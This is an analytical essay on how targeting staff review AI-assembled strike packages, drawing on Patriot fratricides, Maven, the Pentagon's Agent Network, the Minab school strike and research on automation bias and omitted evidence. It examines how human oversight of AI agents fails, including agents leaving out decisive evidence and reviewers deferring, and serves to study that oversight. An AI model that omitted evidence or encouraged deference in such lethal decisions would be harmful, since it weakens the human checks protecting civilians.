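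The Patriot crew's poor situation awareness was clearly part of the problem, but the inquiry traced it to missing equipment and codes, and did not find that watching a screen had dulled their attention. The crew deferred to the computer's classification, though they had little other information. They lacked skills they had never practised, rather than skills they had once had and lost.

Less is publicly known about what the Patriot crew saw before the F/A-18 was shot down. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be ready.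 The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. On that account, the crew misjudged the state of the automation as well as what was in the sky.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a very unlikely error would eventually occur. The board also found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control.

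The Patriot's error rate is much higher when measured as a share of decisions to fire. The board credited it with engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these engagements was a mistake. A targeting staff could make a similar error if it judged its agent by the share of buildings classified correctly, since most of them will be ordinary houses that nobody would attack. Wrong identifications could be much more common among the packages that reach a commander.

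### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for much of his career and studied its crews for the Army after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors and that the Army had not prepared them for the change. Crews spent long periods with nothing to do and then had to decide within moments. Their training consisted largely of routine drills, which taught them to run the equipment but not to recognise when its picture of the sky was wrong. He also thought crews trusted the equipment too uncritically.

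He proposed rethinking what the machine should do and training crews to a much higher standard. More than a decade later, he still considered the Army's training inadequate.

According to Cummings and colleagues, the Army admitted after the accident investigations that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, and that operators commonly lost awareness of aircraft tracks. It also described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

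Still, Hawley's argument goes further than the inquiries. The British inquiry identified gaps in the crew's training but did not show that a better-trained crew would have held its fire. A crew of experts would also have lacked the wider picture of the airspace and received no reply from the Tornado. But they might have known that the computer's criteria were broad, or noticed that the supposed missile was behaving like a jet coming in to land, and waited. Hawley's explanation is plausible, but nobody compared highly trained and ordinarily trained crews in the same situation, and it would take a simulator experiment to show how often such knowledge changes the decision.

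His diagnosis fits newcomers better than veterans, because a soldier whose training consists of drills on an automated system may never learn to judge its classifications. A course on the agent's buttons and menus would not help new analysts in that position.

### A minute for the crew, an afternoon for the reviewer

The largest difference between a Patriot crew and someone reviewing a planned target is time. The crew had about a minute to decide, but the warehouse reviewer can call the civil-military staff about the tents and wait for an answer. The crew also thought a missile was about to hit them and that they might die if they waited, so it was reasonable to fire on weaker evidence. Delaying a strike on the warehouse might give the enemy time to move the missiles, but it rarely puts the reviewer in danger, so she can demand stronger evidence.

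Extra time helps a reviewer only if she uses it to get evidence the agent did not select. The Patriot software's classification criteria were too broad, and an operator could not have discovered this by looking at the symbol for an hour. An agent might similarly classify any large building with trucks outside as a possible missile store. A reviewer could read the finished package all afternoon without learning this, unless somebody had told her how the agent chooses targets or she had seen it make the same mistake before.

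In dynamic targeting, when the missiles are loaded on a truck and ten minutes are left, she may have time for one call. Asking about the clinic would be a better use of it than asking the agent whether it is sure.

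## Targeting cells that use Maven and AI agents

The Maven Smart System covers far more of the work of targeting than the Patriot software, which classified radar tracks. Maven is used from the first satellite image to the order to strike, so its users are the closest real counterparts to the warehouse reviewer. Officials have said much more about how fast these users work than about how well they understand the targets they approve.

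### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to review drone video. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that replaces disconnected systems. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds details from Palantir's demonstrations.

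| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents from more than 150 sources | Assign tasks, add documents |
| Identifying | Draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones | Review and confirm the labels |
| Interpreting | Uses language models to answer questions, find patterns and suggest courses of action | Ask the questions, judge the answers |
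| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft and munitions by time, distance and fuel | Compare the options and choose |
| Striking | Passes on the order and shows the results | Give the order |

Analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's labels, and CSIS says Maven makes this quick and straightforward. The pilots who received a finished route around the storm also found it quick to approve. Speed is an advantage when the label is right, but it may also lead analysts to approve a wrong one.

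It isn't clear whether Maven produces complete target packages. CSIS lists six basic capabilities from Palantir's documents, including target management and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution". The list doesn't include legal review or the estimate of civilian harm, but it isn't exhaustive. An analyst who confirms a yellow box and then builds the rest of the file herself still spends most of the job building rather than reviewing.

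### Agents that offer options within seconds

A newer programme would make her more of a reviewer. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the Agent Network. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the work. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

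Officials stress that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Air Force general David Deptula said that what matters is whether AI supports the process or controls it.

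These assurances are about authority, but a commander with full authority to reject a strike may see no reason to if an agent left out the second informant. In the four-stage model of automation described earlier, the agents would do nearly all of the gathering and analysis, while the assurances cover only deciding and acting. MeriTalk describes the people as supervisors, the role studied in the out-of-the-loop experiments.

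Some intelligence may reach commanders without any analyst reading it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that supplies the military's satellite imagery, said in March 2026 that Maven would begin sending out "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. He added, in remarks SoylentNews reposted from Tom's Hardware, that the template involved no human work and that his agency wanted to use it for everything. If such a product went into a target package, the reviewer might be the first person to look at it.

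The Department of War promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation of the Agent Network, but no results appear to be public. Testing may also have become harder. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to the article SoylentNews reposted. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence official outside the programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was talking about the many agents that Pentagon offices are building for themselves, so the remark is weak evidence of how well the department will monitor this network.

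Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every command in the Marine Corps has been able to get accounts since 1 October, Terrill reported in Military Times. Many of these users probably do no targeting, so the number of target reviewers can't be inferred from these totals.

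### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's savings is about staff. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, writes that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, citing a 2024 report by its own researcher Emelia Probasco. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq.

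The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it may not count the same people on both sides. In the wording CSIS quotes, the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the cell in Iraq "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. If the larger number includes people who supported the cell from elsewhere, a fair count for the corps would include the engineers who maintain Maven and the agencies that supply its data. Communications and sensors also improved between 2003 and 2023, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference.

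The comparison measures only output, which is the more serious gap for assessing reviewers' judgment. Neither CSIS nor CSET gives a rate of wrong identifications for either cell. A small staff could match a large one in targets per day and be better or worse at catching errors.

Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people split these, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 was much slower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, 20 people working twelve-hour days would have about 42 minutes for each target, and 2,000 people would have about 70 hours. Nobody has said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. A reviewer with 42 minutes could easily open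 a no-strike entry but would have far too little time to rebuild a package from its sources.

### Which 97 percent?

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has made the strongest case for automating data gathering. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. This sounds like an experienced officer's rough impression, and he has an obvious interest in the project's success. Even an 80/20 split, though, would be a poor use of a trained analyst's time.

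Stanley has said that staff once needed eight or nine systems to get from identifying a target to striking it, and moved detections between them by hand. Some analysts worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. A commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

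No staff, however skilled, could look at every image, so requiring analysts to do everything by hand means choosing which images to ignore. If nobody would otherwise look at an image, an agent that is sometimes wrong can only add to what the staff know, as long as they treat its finding as a lead to check.

Automation could also give analysts more time to think. An analyst working a 50-hour week would have an hour and a half for analysis, based on Cukor's figures. If software halved the time she spent gathering information and she used the time saved for analysis, she would have nearly 26 hours.

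But his figures treat gathering as if it taught her nothing. One-thirtieth of her gathering time is a little over an hour and a half, so if even that much of it taught her something about the target, she would learn for as long while gathering as while analysing. For the warehouse, the work might divide like this:

| Part of gathering | What it teaches her about the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Logging in to several systems, converting file formats, copying coordinates | Nothing |
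| Finding the clinic's no-strike entry | Little |
| Reading the entry and seeing its date | That it may no longer be true |
| Rejecting an image of a similar roof two streets away | How easily someone could confuse the two buildings |
| Searching for reports of trucks and finding the wholesaler's | Another explanation for the trucks |
| Putting the two informants' reports side by side | That they disagree |

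The top two rows are clerical work, which an agent could take over with almost no loss. In the rest, she decides what counts as evidence. The generation effect suggests she will remember those decisions better if she makes them herself, but it is no reason to have her copy coordinates, which involves no decision. The experiment with the coloured boxes also supports giving the clerical work to an agent in a busy cell, because relieving people of work may leave them more attention for the situation.

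For an area with forty reports, a designer might therefore have the agent fetch everything and let the analyst choose what to use. With four thousand, someone or something has to narrow them down before she starts. If the agent does this, it could show her the reports it set aside, grouped by reason, so that she could check a few marked "wrong building". No experiment described here has compared staff who receive everything an agent fetches with staff who receive only what it selects. That comparison would show more about what an agent can safely take over than Cukor's estimate does.

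Automating one part of a task can save clerical work, while automating another part might reduce situation awareness. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. An application that only sends the report saves the officer typing, but if it also fills in the report, she would not have to describe her situation herself and might learn less about it.

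Commanders decide whether analysts keep the time they save. CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before Maven, and CSET argues for using similar software elsewhere because it needs fewer people and less time. Both gains use up hours that could have gone to analysis. A former senior military official says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces work through their target list and start demanding more. An analyst who spends half as long gathering information may therefore be given twice as many packages.

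### Warnings without measurements

Defense One published that official's comments in a March 2026 article about the effect of AI on military judgment. In the same article, French Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two supreme commanders, said that people who use AI more use their brains differently and need to remain able to criticise its output. The former official thought the Pentagon had been in such a hurry that it might not have taken steps to keep users sharp. Both have relevant experience, but neither offered a measurement, and the official was partly guessing.

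In a Wharton School study, people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. This deference supports the concern about reviewers, but the research in the article concerns language model users in general, not targeting staff with lives at stake. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". A commander who knows that one analyst writes "probable" only when she has real doubts can infer those doubts from the word. If an agent writes every package, he may not be able to infer anyone's doubts from it.

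Probasco, whose 2024 report CSET cites for the staffing comparison, took up the same concern in Foreign Affairs on 20 August 2026. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), her essay examines how the Pentagon's growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgment. Her record makes it hard to attribute the concern to hostility toward the technology. Still, her argument is about what could happen, and only tests of staff over time would show whether it has.

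Wargames come closer to direct observation of the problem. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked a system running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for solutions. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team realised this half an hour into play, and one member answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

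The team knew the plan was flawed when he said it, so he was deferring to the machine despite the evidence in front of him. The team had also begun without AI, and the plan still influenced them. The advice to think first and consult the AI afterwards may not help much if people have not yet worked out an answer of their own, as with the pilot who only wanted to go "north".

In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack with the same AI system available. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But they left out Taiwan, and the AI did not bring it up, so the omission stood until the lead facilitator noticed it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such systems cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One omission is weak evidence for that,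 especially since the students made it too. The exercise better supports having the work reviewed by someone who did not help produce it.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and both exercises were about planning and policy, not reviewing individual targets. Newer models would probably avoid some of GPT-4o's mistakes. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff see models fail in training. This fits the experiment where people who had seen an aid fail checked it more. They also want users to stop and work without the machine whenever it begins to weaken their understanding of the plan. This depends on users noticing, and the air traffic controllers did not notice when their awareness fell.

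Knowing how a model fails may not stay useful for long, either. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026 and began replacing Claude. A reviewer who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn its successor's failures afresh. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude as reliable for compiling target lists, so users had no tested error rate from the developer.

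### What a qualification can show

The armed forces already test analysts on some of this work. The Joint Targeting School gives a practical exam in estimating civilian harm, which analysts complete almost entirely by hand. An analyst's score would be a useful baseline for measuring skill decay, because she could take a comparable exam after a year of working with agents.

The initial exam alone cannot protect her skill for long. A rule must also require her to repeat it at set intervals without the software, much as reactor operators must show each year that they can handle faults. A yearly exam in which the software did the estimate would mostly test whether she could still use the software. The same applies to target location, where an analyst has to work out coordinates precise enough for a weapon. She might keep passing a test on the tool while losing the ability to notice that it had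 matched the wrong roof.

Neither exam would cover the whole package. An analyst can calculate casualties correctly for a clinic that she wrongly believes to be empty. To test whether she can judge if a building is empty, examiners would have to give her conflicting reports and old entries and ask what she could conclude from them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but within two weeks of the strike the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found US forces responsible. According to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which relayed that report, investigators believed that officers at Central Command had worked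 out the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

The fullest public account is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who describe an accumulation of failures:

| Reported failure | What the officials or other sources said |
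|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed a separate school years earlier |
| A lost warning | An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database |
| Haste | The administration's demand for an overwhelming attack left less time to settle the targets |
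| Missing reviewers | Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site |
| Over-reliance on Maven | Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information |

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon has not released its own report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

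If the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, some staff made an error of omission. The account does not show how many staff thought this way, or whether they would have checked the site with more time. It also gives no evidence that they had lost the skill to recognise a school, and at least one analyst had noticed the changes. No one has published what the people who approved the strike knew about the site. They may have known little, but the old database entry could explain that even if automation did not affect their awareness.

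The wrong entry had also been in the database for years. An analyst building the package by hand would have started from the same entry, so the strike could have happened without Maven. She might have pulled a recent image and seen the football pitch and painted walls, but she might also have skipped that check in a rush to prepare a thousand targets.

The officials could not say why staff expected Maven to catch stale information. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often form beliefs about such tools that differ from what the contracts say. A reviewer therefore needs to know which checks the software does not make, and she cannot learn this from a package that lists only the checks it did make.

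Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The person said the functions have already caught some anomalies. The Halden reactor crews had this sort of alarm, but the warehouse reviewer does not. The number of anomalies caught doesn't establish the software's detection rate, because it leaves out the ones the software missed. Staff who expected warnings from Maven before it had these functions will now have more reason to expect them, and may be less likely to open an entry it has not flagged.

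## What the cases share, and how far they predict the review of assembled packages

Nobody has published a detection rate for people who review target packages, whether an agent or an analyst built them, so any prediction about their judgment has to rely on evidence about people doing other work. The table compares the main cases with package review.

| Case | Who | Kind of task | Time to decide | Told of the failure? | What could reveal a mistake, and when | Problem measured |
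|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing roads | Novices | Separate decisions | Own pace | Yes | The program stopped, at once | Situation awareness |
| Routes around storms | Airline pilots | Separate decisions | A three-hour session | No | A second look at the forecast, at any time | Mainly deference |
| Gauges | 24 adults | Continuous watching | Ten seconds | Only that failures happen | The pointer, at once | Deference |
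| Monitoring air traffic | Controllers | Continuous watching | Until aircraft come too close | No | The radar, as aircraft converge | Situation awareness |
| Stuck valve | Reactor crews | Continuous control | Set by the plant | By the instruments | The instruments, during the scenario | Situation awareness |
| Flying without automation | Airline pilots | Continuous control | Seconds to minutes | Not of the instrument faults | The other instruments, at once | Skill |
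| Colonoscopy without AI | Endoscopists | Separate patients | One examination | Yes, the AI was off | A later examination, perhaps years on | Skill or habit |
| Learning a code library | Mostly junior programmers | Separate tasks | One session | Yes, the quiz had no AI | Errors in the code, at once | Skill never acquired |
| Reading AI summaries | The public | Separate topics | Own pace | Nothing failed | Nothing | Depth of knowledge |
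| Matching units to targets | Volunteers | Separate decisions | Seconds | No | Figures on the screen, at once | Deference |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Soldiers | Continuous watching | About a minute | No | The loss of the aircraft, after firing | None separately |
| Reviewing an agent's package | Targeting staff | Separate files | Hours or days, or minutes in dynamic targeting | No | Sources outside the file, or the strike itself, or nothing | None yet |

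The flight planners are the closest match to staff reviewing assembled packages, because they were professionals who received a finished product, had time to examine it and had to find the fault themselves. The volunteers who matched units to targets are the next closest, although they had only seconds. Both experiments mainly measured deference, so we can predict deference with the most confidence.

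The evidence on situation awareness comes mostly from ongoing processes, or from people who knew the machine had stopped. The evidence on skill comes from people working with the automation off. None of these experiments tested how well experts understood a finished file that contained a hidden mistake, or whether they still had the skill to recognise the mistake.

### Control loops and information loops

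*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "out of the loop", one about a control loop and the other about an information loop. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to whoever is in control, and instructions flow back to the machinery. Someone in an information loop simply knows what is going on, as when a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project. Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the loss of information.

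A person can be in the control loop without being in the information loop, or the reverse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells the pilot to watch the catapult launch closely but keep his hands off the stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably than he can. During the launch, he is in the information loop but not the control loop. The warehouse reviewer is in the opposite position, because she can stop the strike but may know very little about the warehouse.

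She also rarely has to take over a running process. If the agent crashes, everybody notices, and in deliberate targeting the half-finished package can wait. The students who were slow to take control of the boxes, and the participants in the meta-analysis who did worse after a breakdown, did not have that time. Findings about takeover are therefore less relevant to package review than findings about understanding and checking. They matter more in dynamic targeting, where a late package may be useless. They also matter if the agent is unavailable for weeks and the staff have to go back to building packages themselves, although by then the main problem would be lost skill.

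The findings on understanding hold even when no one has to take over from a machine. People who read summaries had less to say about their subject although nothing had failed, and controllers who only watched found conflicts later although they had no machine to take over from. The findings on checking don't depend on a takeover either, so they also apply to the review of assembled packages.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that decision systems have no return path, because the outcome of a decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of information behind it. That is too strong for targeting, since US doctrine ends the cycle with an assessment of the strike, but the return path can be poor. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that commanders may see the effects of a strike through the same data systems that informed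 the decision, and so infer the outcome instead of observing it. For example, a satellite image can show that the warehouse roof has collapsed but not whether there were missiles under it.

### Feedback that comes late or never

Reviewers may not learn for weeks, if ever, that they approved a wrong package. This should make deference worse, because people who had seen an aid fail in training checked it more, and reviewers who never hear of a failure lack that experience.

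The lack of feedback may help her in one respect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for common or rare targets. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. They probably learned how rare the targets were from hundreds of messages confirming that there was nothing to find.

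Targeting staff get no such messages, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much rarity alone will make them miss. The average effect may also be too high because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience may not protect an analyst from this effect. However, all the participants searched pictures, and nobody has repeated the comparison with written files.

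### Evidence the agent left out

Evidence the agent leaves out lowers detection more than any other difference between package review and the experiments. The flight planners had all the weather maps and the volunteers had all the figures, but a package reviewer has only what the agent included. (These omissions are the agent's mistakes, whereas the errors of omission described earlier happen when people miss something because a machine did not flag it.)

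*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but nothing in a brief indicates which precedent is missing. The paper concludes that finding the gap means redoing the work.

AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked AI judges to compare doctors' notes with transcripts of the consultations. The judges scored a note below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63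 percent of the time when a fact had been removed. Guessing would give 50 percent.

People may not have this blind spot. In a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source beside them found about half of the omissions. So a person can find some gaps without redoing everything, provided she reads the source. But the clinicians had only one document to compare with the note, and an agent may have searched four thousand.

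### Time, colleagues and expertise

Time pressure lowers detection and makes package review more like the experiments that found the most deference. But a reviewer with plenty of time may still avoid a check that takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's labels and fixed fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A staff could therefore improve detection somewhat by showing the age of the clinic's entry on the first page instead of two clicks away.

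Review by a team can raise or lower detection. If three people each catch 30 percent of wrong packages and their misses are independent, together they catch 66 percent. Their misses will rarely be that independent if they read the same file. Pooling the answers of Litvak's AI reviewers improved detection of most errors but not of the seven deletions.

People may also try less hard when they know a colleague has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. According to earlier research discussed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, loafing is more likely when the other team member performs well, and a poor performer can make people work harder. A lawyer who receives packages from an excellent agent and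 a careful analyst would have two reasons to put in less effort. A staff could reduce the risk by having the second reviewer write down her findings before seeing the first reviewer's.

Experts probably detect more errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did something close to their real work. All the participants in the four studies that found no such bias were experts doing work of this kind. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful.

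The one military comparison suggests the same. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. The cadets made their own identification, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The cadets also answered before they saw the advice, whereas a package reviewer starts with the agent's answer.

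Expertise doesn't make people immune to automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found it in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. A force also can't count on maintaining expertise if its new analysts only review packages and never build them.

### What a reviewer could catch from the warehouse file

These differences affect the two halves of the warehouse package unequally.

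| Problem | Can she catch it from the file alone? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's no-strike entry is 26 months old | Yes | Two clicks |
| The low casualty estimate depends on that entry | Yes | Tracing the estimate back to its source |
| Only one informant reported missiles | Yes | Noticing that nobody confirms his report |
| There are tents in the clinic's yard | Only if last week's image is one of the three | Skill in reading images |
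| A second informant says the crates have left | Only if the agent put him in the annex | Otherwise, the raw reports |
| Trucks also came when a plumbing wholesaler used the building | No, unless the agent mentions it | Business records or older images |
| Patients sleep in the tents | No | A call to the civil-military staff |

The file contains enough information for the reviewer to stop the 02:00 strike. The date alone shows that nobody knows who is in the clinic at night, so she does not have to find the tents. If she approves the strike anyway, she has probably deferred to the agent, unless she had no time to look or no longer understands what an old entry implies.

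The missile store is a harder case. She can see that the finding depends on one informant and some trucks, and she can ask for more. But the agent may have left out the two facts most likely to change her mind, the second informant's report and the wholesaler. She could read the file with full attention and skill and still reasonably believe that the warehouse holds missiles, so a commander who found out later should not conclude that she had been complacent.

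### How many wrong packages get through

Poorer detection does not necessarily mean more mistaken strikes, because agents may also make fewer mistakes than people do. The number of wrong packages that a staff approves is

packages × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Built by people | Assembled by agents | Assembled by agents, five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
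| Packages | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong before review | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong packages that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong packages approved | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.5 |

Reviewers of the agents' packages catch half as large a share of the errors as before, yet almost the same number get through per hundred. The two arrangements let through equal numbers when 100 × 0.03 × (1 − *d*) = 2, where *d* is the share of the agents' errors that reviewers catch, which makes *d* one-third. If reviewers catch more than a third, fewer wrong packages get through than before, even if the reviewers understand each target less well. If the agents' error rate fell below 2 percent, fewer would get through even if reviewers caught none of the errors.

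Volume has a separate effect, as the last column shows. Reviewers would have to catch 87 percent of the errors to bring the number of wrong packages down from 10.5 to two. If the staff has not grown, they would have a fifth of the time for each package.

A fall in detection can even be a sensible response to a better agent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models someone who checks AI drafts and weighs the time she spends against the harm from errors she misses. As long as the drafts are bad enough to be worth checking, a better AI saves her time but doesn't change how many wrong drafts she misses as a share of all drafts. Suppose a reviewer of human-built packages misses flaws in 2 percent of all the packages she reviews. Under the model, she would miss flaws in 2 percent of the agents' packages too. If 3 percent of the agents' packages were flawed, she would be catching only a third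 of the flawed ones. If a flaw takes an hour to find on average, she would cut her checking from 55 minutes per package to 24.

In the model, a little misplaced trust is also enough to undo this. If she believed the agents were wrong in 2 percent of packages instead of 3, she would stop checking altogether, and three wrong packages in every hundred would get through. Lijo tested false confidence on an AI reviewer, though not on people. When he told it the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

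In the model, stopping at 2 percent makes sense only if the staff considers a wrong strike about as bad as 50 hours of extra work, which places a low value on the lives at risk. No commander would say so openly, but one who gives reviewers 24 minutes per package has in effect made that judgment.

Omitted evidence raises the share of detectable errors that reviewers must catch to break even. Lijo assumes that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any flaw, but a reviewer cannot discover an informant who is not in the file by reading it. Suppose one of the three wrong packages in every hundred is wrong because of missing evidence. Reviewers must then catch half of the other two to break even, instead of a third of all three. If two of the three are wrong because of missing evidence, reviewers must catch every remaining error. A force that wants to know whether agents have made its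 targeting safer therefore needs to measure omissions separately from errors in what the packages contain.

The formula also ignores sound packages that reviewers reject. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This can happen when people overrule correct advice. But when the AI is better than the person, the two together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person did before. The review therefore does not show that better models lead to poorer outcomes, though Wilson and colleagues infer that they may.

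Errors may also cluster. Analysts who build packages separately make different mistakes, but one faulty update to an agent could put the same mistake into every package it assembles that night. The expected number of errors over a year might not change, but the worst night would have many more of them.

### Which remedy helps with which problem

Leaving part of the work to the person, as in the experiment with the robot, is the remedy for poor situation awareness with the best experimental support. In targeting, the analyst might write the paragraph on who is in the clinic at 02:00 while the agent fetches the documents. Critiquing software like the blood bank's would leave her the whole task. Analysts who do part of the work also practise part of the skill, but they can still defer to the agent on everything they did not write.

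Training people with failures and planting errors in their ordinary work both have some support as remedies for deference. Airports already use the second method by projecting pictures of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known T to a block of 250 and showed the students the answer each time, they found more of the other Ts, with hardly any false alarms.

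The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at things that resembled that letter and did not inspect more of the display. A staff should therefore plant many kinds of error, and it must have a reliable way to withdraw every planted package before anyone acts on it.

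According to Becker and colleagues, the students improved mainly because they came to expect more targets, and less because of the feedback itself. Planted errors therefore cannot serve equally well as a remedy and as a test, because the more effective they are as a remedy, the more they inflate the test score.

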